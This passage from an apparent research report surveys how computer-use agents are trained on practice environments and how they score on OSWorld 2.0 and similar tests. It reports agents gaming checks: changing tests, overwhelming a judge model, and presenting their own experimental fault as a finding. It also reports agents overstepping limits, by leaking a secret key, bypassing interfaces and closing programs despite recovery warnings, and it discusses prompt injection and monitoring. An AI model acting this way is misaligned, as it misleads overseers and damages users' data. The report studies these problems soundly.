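| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its verifier | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The report of Anthropic's $1 billion discussions dates from September 2025. Most of these figures come from anonymous interviews, so they are better for judging the size of the market than for comparing suppliers.

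The CUA-Gym tasks would have cost between $6.4 million and $64 million at $200 to $2,000 each, which explains the interest in having coding agents write them. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers have a coding model produce "a buggy website which isn't useful".

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that a bad task wastes the computing power spent on it. At the prices Mechanize used, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50, and it expected the cost per task to rise about fivefold within a year. Barber and Denain cite its estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task. If that estimate is right, a buyer who saves a few hundred dollars by choosing a worse task can lose more than that in wasted computing. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers accept this argument.

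Copying a company's website can also cause legal trouble. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Div Garg's start-up built a near-perfect replica of the United Airlines site, including the company's logo. After United sent a takedown notice, Garg renamed the replica "Fly Unified".

Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, warns that open models will fall further behind if start-ups sell good environments only to a few large companies. The CUA-Gym team planned to release its tasks and web applications for anyone to use.

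### How much practice improves a model

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, was one of the first detailed accounts of this kind of training on a large scale. It describes several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and a separate system running browser games with sped-up clocks. After each round of practice, the best attempts became demonstrations for the next version of the model, while the weaker ones went into an earlier, broader stage of training. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5% on OSWorld and 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web.

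These scores don't show how much the practice contributed, because the team also trained the model on tutorials and human demonstrations. The team had first tried adding reasons to recordings afterwards, but could hardly reconstruct what people had been thinking. It then asked people to think aloud as they worked, including beginners who were working out unfamiliar tasks. Someone narrating this way could even mention the accountant's phone call.

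The *CUA-Gym* experiments come closer to measuring the effect of practice alone. Wang and colleagues first trained two Qwen3.5 models on 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had them practise on about 11,000 tasks.

| Test | Smaller model before | Smaller model after | Larger model before | Larger model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 72.6% |
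| WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The "before" scores are from the original models. After imitating Claude's trajectories, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, so its whole gain came from practice. It also learned to send several actions at once when it didn't need to check the screen between them, which shortened its attempts by 33 to 45%. Training didn't reward this directly, but each attempt had a limited number of steps, and attempts that finished in time scored higher.

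Wang and colleagues argue that a variety of environments provides gains that more trajectories can't, but their experiment gives this only weak support. Spreading 3,000 of Claude's trajectories over 80 environments instead of 10 produced a modest improvement, and doubling the trajectories in the 80 environments produced a much larger one. They did not try 6,000 trajectories in 10 environments, which would have shown whether more data could make up for less variety. The students also only imitated Claude and did no practice of their own.

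Reinforcement learning improved Qwen-CUA less, whose developers had already trained it on many demonstrations. In the last round, its score on tasks held back for testing rose from 73.4% to 77.0% after 800 updates, then fell to 76.2% by the end.

### NorthCUA's three stages

NorthCUA reports results after each stage of a method that combines demonstrations with practice, which makes it a useful example of how the two fit together. Its three models, built from Qwen3.5, have 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters.

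The first stage taught the models general skill with software. It used more than 100,000 trajectories that an evaluator model had judged successful, with over four million steps in dozens of applications. It also used about 40,000 examples of finding a single element on a screen. The second stage used only about 3,000 trajectories, but they averaged roughly 100 steps, and each had passed a scripted verifier. In the third stage, the models practised on about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks.

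OSWorld 2.0 has two kinds of score. Binary completion counts only tasks that meet every requirement, while the partial score gives credit for the parts an agent gets right. The largest model scored as follows:

| Test | After broad training | After long demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 75.8% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | 9.3% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
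| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 30.6% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| WebArena-Verified | 69.1% | 69.6% | 73.9% |

The original Qwen3.5 model of this size scored 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified, though possibly under different test conditions. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the total gain on that test. The long demonstrations made the most difference on OSWorld 2.0, while practice helped more on websites. For the 35-billion-parameter model, practice raised the partial score from 46.3% to 50.1%, but the share of tasks it fully completed stayed at 18.5%.

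These figures understate the value of environments, because the demonstrations in the second stage also came from tasks with verifiers. The team couldn't have collected them in the same way without resettable software and reliable checks. Reinforcement learning also came last, after the easiest gains had been made. NorthCUA is good evidence that environments are valuable, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the best way to use them.

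OpenAI has long combined methods too, and its first computer-use model combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning. More recent information is second-hand. *OpenAI brings Computer Use to ChatGPT so it can run tasks* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by Stephen Council of Business Insider, in which OpenAI staff said that their tools had caught up with Anthropic's. *OpenAI Nears Goal of AI Agents Proficiently Operating Computers*, an unsigned Daily News summary of what seems to be the same report, lists the ingredients as screenshots, human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and adds that the agent now reads the structure of web pages as well as pixels. The summary gives no proportions and names no source for the list, so it's only a rough guide to OpenAI's method.

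### When almost every attempt fails

Practice works poorly on tasks that the model almost never completes. If it succeeds in 2% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. A group of 64 has about a 73% chance of containing at least one, but requires eight times as many machines or much more time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

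The NorthCUA team ran at least five trial attempts at each task and practised only on those with mixed results. For harder tasks, it saved the machine's state whenever an attempt reached a useful intermediate goal. In one task, the agent had to build and render a greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender. One attempt left the glass opaque, which hid the interior. Two others started from the same saved scene, with the frame and furniture already in place, and completed the task. Such successes can then become demonstrations for the second stage.

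Partial credit also helps, because it separates attempts that would otherwise all score zero. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when only one attempt scores, the size of its score doesn't affect its advantage. If one attempt earns half a point and the other seven earn nothing, the first gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had finished the task. Training then strongly encourages a half-finished attempt until a better one appears.

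*PRO-CUA* (2026) uses a model to grade individual steps without waiting for the final result, so the agent can learn from the good steps in a failed attempt. On three tests with online websites, this worked better than imitating successful attempts or rewarding steps by fixed rules. However, the grader must be able to recognise a good step before the task's outcome is known.

### Slow and fragile software

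A model can check its answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, but in a desktop task it has to wait for the program to open, respond and save. NorthCUA's smallest model averaged 617 seconds per web task in a speed test that covered only tasks it could complete. At that speed, eight attempts at each of 2,000 tasks would take about 114 days on one machine, or a little under three hours on 1,000 machines.

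The machines also crash, and expensive processors may sit idle until the machines restart. *Computer-Use 2.0* (Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt, 2026) recommends keeping prepared machines running so that training doesn't wait for a desktop. NorthCUA updates the model while attempts are still running, so one attempt may span two versions of the model, and the training software has to record which version chose each action.

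Screenshots also make the training data large. One batch of NorthCUA's data typically took up 111 gibibytes before compression and 2.7 afterwards. These problems use up time and money, but they are easier to fix than a bad verifier because more machines and better engineering reduce them.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The Python verifier for the budget task checks only cell B4, so an agent that changed B4 correctly but deleted every other row would receive full marks. A stricter verifier could compare all the other cells with the original file, but somebody has to think of that before training starts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers inspect only the final state and can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

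Mistakes by the verifier do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts fail but the verifier accepts one. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, so the model learns to repeat whatever fooled the verifier. Fara-7B's judges reportedly accepted 16.7% of failed attempts. At that false positive rate, about 77% of groups with eight failures would contain at least one false success.

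Agents have exploited weaknesses in how their work is judged. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents in changing environments, reports that an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which overwhelmed the model judging them. Adding a check on the style of the answers solved the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that coding agents could pass by looking up the original fix for a bug or by changing the tests. The paper argues that a more secure starting environment can't prevent all such shortcuts, because they depend on how the agent decides to look for information. The researchers also monitor what the agent does during the attempt.

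A rising reward therefore doesn't prove that an agent is improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how the reward can rise while real performance falls, and proposes a correction based on a separate audit of some of the answers. The industry people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said that making a verifier secure takes "many many iterations".

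### From copies to live software

Even good copies of real software are incomplete. CUA-Gym's web applications don't reproduce real logins, slow connections, limits on requests or links to other companies' services. An agent could master the copy of a travel site and then fail on the real one when the payment page times out.

Wang and colleagues cite WebArena as evidence that the skills transfer, since the models had not trained on its sites. Scores there rose by 3.7 and 2.0 points, less than on OSWorld-Verified. WebArena's sites are copies too, so the result shows that skills can transfer between sets of copies but doesn't test whether they transfer to live websites. *RecreationWorld* (2026) also reports initial evidence that training in its environments improves results on outside tests of coding and computer use.

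The Fara-1.5 experiment with copies of four websites tested transfer to live software more directly, and success on the real sites rose. However, the model learned by imitating a teacher's attempts, and it was tested on the same sites that had been copied. Researchers could measure how far practice carries over by letting a model practise only in copies and testing it before and after on live sites that nobody had copied.

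In August 2026 Zhou Yu, a researcher at Columbia University, still considered it hard to build an agent that works on any web page, application or operating system, according to Drecksler. Copies also remove the consequences of mistakes. An agent can delete a customer's records during practice without harming anyone, and training doesn't discourage such mistakes unless the verifier checks for them. James Sun said that on live computers, OpenAI's agents ask for permission before they send data or delete anything.

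## How much computer work agents can now complete

Agents complete most two-minute tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and they succeed more often than the people who set the human baseline. The strongest agents have fully completed about a third of tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two. Greg Brockman's remark that GPT-6 Astra can do anything a person can do with a computer is therefore fairly accurate about operating software, but it greatly overstates the model's ability to finish long tasks.

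### Two-minute tasks

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 38.1% on OSWorld in January 2025. Future Humanism (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026, passing the human baseline of 72.4%. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June. The largest NorthCUA model later scored 88.6%. All but the first of these scores come from the revised OSWorld-Verified, so the gain since 2025 is approximate.

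An agent that beats the human baseline of 72.4% isn't necessarily an expert, because the people who set that baseline failed more than a quarter of the tasks. The tasks are also short, with the median taking a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and they rarely involve more than one or two programs. An agent with a high score can find the right controls and carry out a self-contained request, but the tasks barely test whether it would remember at step 250 a rule it read at step 10.

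### The design of OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test agents on longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. The tasks use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host, including an email service, a bank and a team chat.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines to find the account codes, collects receipts from email, matches them to bank charges, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. Then it fills in the claim on an old reimbursement portal. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. Another model plays the user, working from a limited set of facts.

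Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Programs check most of them by inspecting the final files and databases, and a model judges the rest, which make up about 12% of the total score. Two people completed every task to confirm that it was possible. The team also had agents attempt the tasks and looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, a check that covered only the stops along a route would accept a driving route when the task called for a walking route.

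Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and the designers deliberately included difficulties that earlier tests lacked. Because the tasks are not a random sample of computer work, an agent that completes 20% of them might complete a much larger or smaller share of the tasks in a particular office.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

The best agent in the June results, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the average score on the others was:

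(54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

How useful 43% is depends on the work. A half-finished slide presentation may save somebody an hour, but an expense claim with the wrong account code may waste more time than it saves, because an employee has to find and correct the mistake.

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task. In the later official results, Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks at $28.43 per attempt, which comes to about $91 per completed task. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

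*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that strong agents all make similar partial progress and differ mainly in how often they finish a task. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5, but their partial scores were closer, at 54.8% and 49.5%. Opus 4.8 also wrote six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5.

### Scores since June 2026

Published scores for newer agents often mix the two measures. The table separates them.

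| Agent | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | – |
| NorthCUA, 35 billion parameters | 18.5% | 50.1% |
| NorthCUA, 397 billion parameters | 30.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 70.2% (offline subset) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% (offline subset) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% (offline subset) |

The last three partial scores come from OpenAI. The main text of its Astra announcement gives 72.6% without specifying the type of score, but the results table labels it as partial. It covers only the tasks that work without internet access, in an August version of the benchmark. Franzen repeats the number and mentions the subset, but not that the score is partial. The nearest equivalent to compare with 72.6% is 54.8%, and even that comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Comparing 72.6% with Opus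 4.8's 20.6% would make it look as if agents had more than tripled their completion rate in under three months.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, calls the 73% scored by Simular's agent Sai a success rate and infers that agents could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help. This follows only if Sai fully completed 73% of the tasks, which is unlikely because Cross compares Sai's score with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is close to Sol's partial score and about twice the best completion rates in the table.

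Claude Opus 5 has scores for both partial progress and finished work, but on different sets of tasks. If Astra turns partial progress into finished work at a similar rate, it probably completes 30% to 40% of the tasks. This is only an estimate, and a model that is better at checking its work could complete many more. Scores for other Claude models also need careful interpretation, because OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its safety and performance report on Claude Fable 5.1.

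The smaller specialised models do well for their size. The 35-billion-parameter NorthCUA, with its note-taking harness, completed almost as many tasks as Opus 4.8. Among the larger models, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use as one of the improvements in its newer models. Recent tests of simulated and real office work give a better idea of what GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 can finish.

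### Compounding errors and recovery

The original OSWorld takes about 30 steps per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. At 99% reliability per step, with independent errors and no repairs, the chances of finishing are:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 4%

An agent could therefore match people on the short test and fail almost every task on the long one, even if its accuracy at each step were the same on both. Opus 4.7 scored about 78% on OSWorld-Verified and 13.9% on OSWorld 2.0. Applying the same formula to the 78% predicts about 7% on the longer tasks, so the model did better than simple compounding suggests.

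Recovery is one likely reason. If an agent makes an error on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those errors, its chance of finishing *n* steps becomes:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With errors on 1% of steps, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. This raises the success rate by 23 points on the short tasks, and makes success likely on the long ones, where the agent would otherwise almost certainly fail. An agent that types 150 into cell B5 by mistake can undo it in a few steps if it notices. It can't undo a sent email or payment this way, so it has to catch those errors before it acts.

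Current agents spend little effort fixing their own mistakes. In the trajectories that XLANG Lab analysed, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. These agents failed most of their tasks, so the low figure doesn't mean that they made few mistakes.

The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong. When Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, its average number of steps fell from 190 to 103, while its total number of actions rose from 190 to 482. If each step carried an independent risk of failure, completion should have risen from 18.5% to about 40%, and if each action did, it should have fallen to about 1%. It rose to 20.6%, or about two more tasks. Failure seems to depend less on the number of clicks than on a few decisions about what the task requires, since one wrong decision can make the task fail even when the clicks are correct.

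### Where long tasks go wrong

The failures that *OSWORLD 2.0* describes fit this explanation. In one task, the agent approves purchase requests while colleagues send messages. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following the first version of the instructions. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval for one employee.

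Both agents could operate the software, but they lacked an accurate, current record of the task, including the rules that applied, the items already handled and the facts still missing. The lowest scores came on tasks where agents had to infer information missing from the instruction, track many items, choose between conflicting sources, or respond to changes. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

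Agents also treat submitting work as proof of success. In the expense task, an agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the claim, but a submitted claim can still have wrong fields or missing documents. In the design program FreeCAD, agents read the dimensions from a drawing and built a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. Checking the bracket against the drawing would have revealed the problem, though the agents would have needed to know which measurements to compare.

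The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is further evidence that better clicking isn't enough. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding (locating the right element on a screen), the error rate fell by about two-thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of credit missed fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of grounding, but it does show that grounding was not the main obstacle.

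Some failures come from the delay between looking at the screen and acting. On a travel site in OSWorld 2.0, an agent identified the close button of a moving pop-up but clicked where the button had been.

### Task length and other kinds of difficulty

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task models could complete half the time in several domains. It measured a task's length by the time a person takes to do it. The estimate was an hour or more for many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes for OSWorld and the web benchmark WebArena.

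Agents have since improved considerably, but the newer results support only a rough estimate of the task length they can handle. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed about 78% of the short OSWorld-Verified tasks, but only 20 to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. If the two sets were otherwise similar, the task length at which mid-2026 models succeed half the time would be between two and 45 minutes. The OSWorld 2.0 tasks are also harder in other ways, so the true figure could be higher.

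Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. No model in XLANG Lab's comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that lasted longer. Partial scores stayed high, so the agents were still doing some of the work.

The time a task takes a person doesn't fully predict whether an agent will succeed. METR found a strong relationship for software engineering, but XLANG Lab found a weaker one for general computer use. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. These percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, so a single task could change them a lot. Still, tasks involving moving pop-ups or edited videos can be quick for a person but difficult for an agent that receives only occasional screenshots.

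Games provide the opposite example. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report on Epoch AI's tests with Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which an agent has to click the right things on screen and play for long stretches without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. Agents can evidently manage a long task when the rules stay the same and most of what matters is visible on screen.

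At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of its runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is almost ten years old, so models had also learned about it from text. But Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, which came out in 2026 and is easier at that level, so its skill doesn't depend entirely on having read about the original.

### Tests on an organisation's own work

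Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failing the task, because Epoch AI would reject or revise the work if an employee submitted it. The 65% is more like a partial score on OSWorld 2.0 than a completion rate. The models may have met the easier requirements and left the difficult ones, so the score doesn't mean that they could replace 65% of the staff or save 65% of their time.

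In one research task, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have needed to ask why so many answers were blank and check the experiment for faults before blaming the models, which greater skill at operating a computer would not have provided.

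Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a simple one. Models generally did better on coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, than on work that required judgement.

Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes a test harder, so its scores can understate progress. Average scores are also a poor guide to usefulness, because an employer can hand over a task that an agent reliably does well even if the agent still fails at the rest of the job.

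A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The test covers one small research organisation, and an office that mostly processes standard forms might get better results.

The best model looks more capable in a test of simulated workdays. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities changed and the model had to follow an organisation's rules. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. ORGWorld is a different kind of test from OSWorld 2.0, so Fable 5.2's score is weak evidence of how many of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks it would finish. The wide spread in scores means that an employer's experience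 will depend heavily on which model it chooses.

### Speed

OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People take a median of 96 minutes on the full set. Astra is therefore probably faster than a skilled person, although its attempts may leave part of the work undone. OpenAI says Astra and an updated harness together make agents 1.9 times as fast on the web benchmark Mind2Web.

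The user doesn't have to watch an agent during a 40-minute task, so the time spent checking the result often matters most. Delegating a calendar that an employee can check in two minutes is worthwhile even when the agent is slow, but a faster agent saves very little if checking a financial report takes as long as writing it. Agents that reliably verify their own work would save users more time than agents that work faster.

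### Side effects and safety limits

An agent can finish a task and still cause damage that its instructions didn't cover. In one OSWorld 2.0 case, an agent uploaded a software project but also published a secret access key in one of the files. Another agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. A score based only on the requested result wouldn't reflect either problem, so XLANG Lab added separate safety checks to some tasks.

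Agents also used forceful workarounds to get past obstacles. In 216 attempts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings, which could destroy a user's unsaved work.

Newer models appear to be safer. On an internal test of computer-use safety by OpenAI, which sells Astra, Astra failed 2.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. An automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions reduced the rates to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent will cause harm in ordinary use.

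Even a low failure rate matters when the damage is permanent, and the number of incidents grows with the number of tasks. OpenAI therefore has Astra wait for the user's answer on consequential decisions, and a separate monitoring system can stop activity that looks unauthorised. The company acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while for developers who use the API, the task stops. So an agent that could finish a job alone in a test may need a person available when it works with real accounts.

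Prompt injection makes unsupervised work harder still, because a long task exposes the agent to more emails and web pages that could contain an attacker's instructions. OSWorld 2.0 rewards skills such as noticing a message that arrives halfway through a purchase and changing the plan if a manager has lowered the budget. But the agent must also ignore a message that imitates the manager and asks it to pay a different supplier. Ignoring every new message would be safer, but the agent would then fail the legitimate task. To work alone, the agent needs a reliable way to tell who is entitled to change its instructions. Otherwise, a person needs to confirm the change before any money moves.

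## Whether screen training produces general ability or follows from it

Between 2024 and 2026, agents became far better at using computers, and the models behind them also improved at almost everything else. Some people think that training on computer work builds abilities, such as planning, that carry over to other tasks. Others think that general models come first and that screen skill is then easy to add. If the second view is right, a company that wants general AI could put its money into better models and leave screen training until last.

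Transfer occurs when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. It can run outwards, from computer work to other tasks, or inwards, from subjects such as mathematics to computer work. Evidence for one direction doesn't rule out the other.

### Karpathy's judgement on Universe

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe at OpenAI and co-wrote *World of Bits*, thinks general language models have to come before computer-use agents, because training on text gives a network both knowledge and ways of solving problems. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that his project had come "way too early". He had always doubted that games would lead to AGI and wanted an agent that could do office work, like an accountant, but rewards were too rare for such an agent to learn from.

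The history of the field supports Karpathy's view that general ability comes before screen skill. DeepMind's 2022 agent, which didn't start from a language model, needed about 23,000 demonstrations for each small browser task. But Karpathy also listed computer use among the things agents still couldn't do, and expected the whole list to take about a decade. His estimate was too pessimistic for short tasks, since agents passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified within months.

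Claude learned basic screen use in 2024 after training on only a few simple programs. But the later gains came while companies were spending heavily on practice environments, which suggests that they needed more than a stronger model.

### FDM-1's drive around the block

FDM-1, the model trained on screen video, is an exception to Karpathy's order because it did not start from a language model. After Standard Intelligence trained it on less than an hour of driving data, it steered a real car around a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys in a web interface. It may have learned something from screen video about movement and control that isn't specific to software.

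A video of the drive can't establish that, because another model might have done as well after the same hour. But the company also gave the same data to a model that had FDM-1's video encoder and no training on internet video. Both had to predict whether the driver would press left, right or nothing. FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy, well above the other model, and improved faster with more data.

So the earlier training helped, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it did. Standard Intelligence mentions video game playthroughs among the screen recordings available online, so FDM-1 may have been trained on many hours of driving games. Its training data also included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts. A better control would be a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary video, such as films. Accuracy at predicting key presses is also a poor measure of driving ability, because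 on a straight road the correct prediction is usually no key press.

### From desktop games to robot arms

The D2E project has a clearer baseline. Choi and colleagues had 14 people record 335 hours of play in 31 computer games, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on 259 of those hours to predict the players' keyboard and mouse input. They then fine-tuned both this model and a copy that had not been trained on the games, using robot demonstrations.

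On LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the games raised the success rate from 84.8% to 96.6%. With a real arm that had to put a cube in a box, the rate rose from 70% to 80%, or three more successes in 30 attempts. The recorded games made no difference on a navigation test, where both models scored 75.3%. Adding 1,055 hours of automatically labelled YouTube gameplay raised the navigation score to 83.3% but lowered the LIBERO score to 92.2%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the arm needs precise examples, while navigation depends more on planning.

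In November 2026 Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, used 223 hours of the same recordings on a model already designed for robots. Besides predicting the player's input, the model learned to anticipate the next second of video. Its LIBERO score rose from 85.9% to 90.6%. The two studies found their gains in different places:

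| LIBERO tasks | Gain in Choi and colleagues | Gain in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different layouts | +1.4 points | +9.2 points |
| Different objects | +1.4 points | +6.8 points |
| Different goals | +5.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Long tasks | +39.4 points | +2.4 points |
| Average | +11.8 points | +4.7 points |

Long tasks account for more than four-fifths of the D2E gain. If games taught planning in general, they should have helped with long tasks in the second study as well, but the results there were mixed. Success at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 of 50 attempts, while success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24.

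D2E's large gain may partly reflect its short robot training, which lasted a tenth as long as the schedule it was based on. The copy that was not trained on games improved little in about the first 1,000 steps, so it might have caught up with longer training. Each LIBERO figure in D2E also comes from a single training run.

Neither study gave the comparison model other training in place of the games. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the game data from that of extra training. Even if the games caused the whole improvement, better control of a robot arm falls short of the general gains in reasoning and persistence that the learning argument requires.

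### Agents trained on games

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a much larger attempt to build general skill from games. The agent uses only the mouse and keyboard, and its training included more than 20,000 hours of play. When the team added 200 billion tokens from other games, the agent's success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. Adding general image and text data, along with recordings of agents doing other work, raised it to 72%.

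Game-TARS also did well in games it had not practised. In the shooter Doom, it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every map. In two of four browser games, its best run beat the best score of people new to the game. But each addition of data also meant more training, so the variety of the data may not be the only cause of the Minecraft gains. ByteDance wanted to turn a game player into a general computer user, but the published tests cover only games and simulators.

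One of those tests suggests that games require separate skills. When the agent had to reason before every move, its score in the number puzzle 2048 rose from 445 to 986, but its Doom score fell from 13.2 to 7.2. Practice in a fast game might therefore improve reactions without improving deliberate planning.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of separation directly in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*. They had a coding agent write small games, along with programs that could play them well by reading hidden information, such as the enemies' positions. A four-billion-parameter model trained on 150 hours of this play averaged 0.64 on five 3D games built with software that none of its training games used. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.47.

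The researchers also trained versions of the model on one kind of game at a time and tested each on three unfamiliar games:

| Training games | Shooting test | Obstacle course | Dodging test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Running and jumping | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| None (random actions) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Each skill carried over to a game that looked different but used the same skill, but hardly at all to the other two games. Some combinations did harm. Adding running and jumping to the dodging games lowered the dodging score from 0.74 to 0.43, because the agent kept moving forward and fell. Office tasks may have more in common than these games do, and a larger model might transfer more. Still, transfer was narrow in the most direct test here of whether practice at one kind of screen task helps with another.

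### Mathematics that improves screen agents

In *Breaking the Data Barrier*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on other kinds of data improves a model's screen work. They started with Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images and text. They trained copies of it on 11 kinds of extra data, usually 150,000 examples of each, and then trained every copy on the same 56,000 or so examples of screen work. For WebArena, the table below gives both the share of tasks completed and the average progress through them.

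| Extra data | WebArena, completed | WebArena, progress | AndroidWorld, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 26.3% | 9.0% |
| Mathematics in text only | 10.9% | 31.9% | 14.4% |
| Predicting what code does | 9.0% | 29.2% | 14.9% |
| Understanding screens | 7.1% | 27.4% | 14.0% |
| Turning web screenshots into code | 6.6% | 28.0% | 9.9% |
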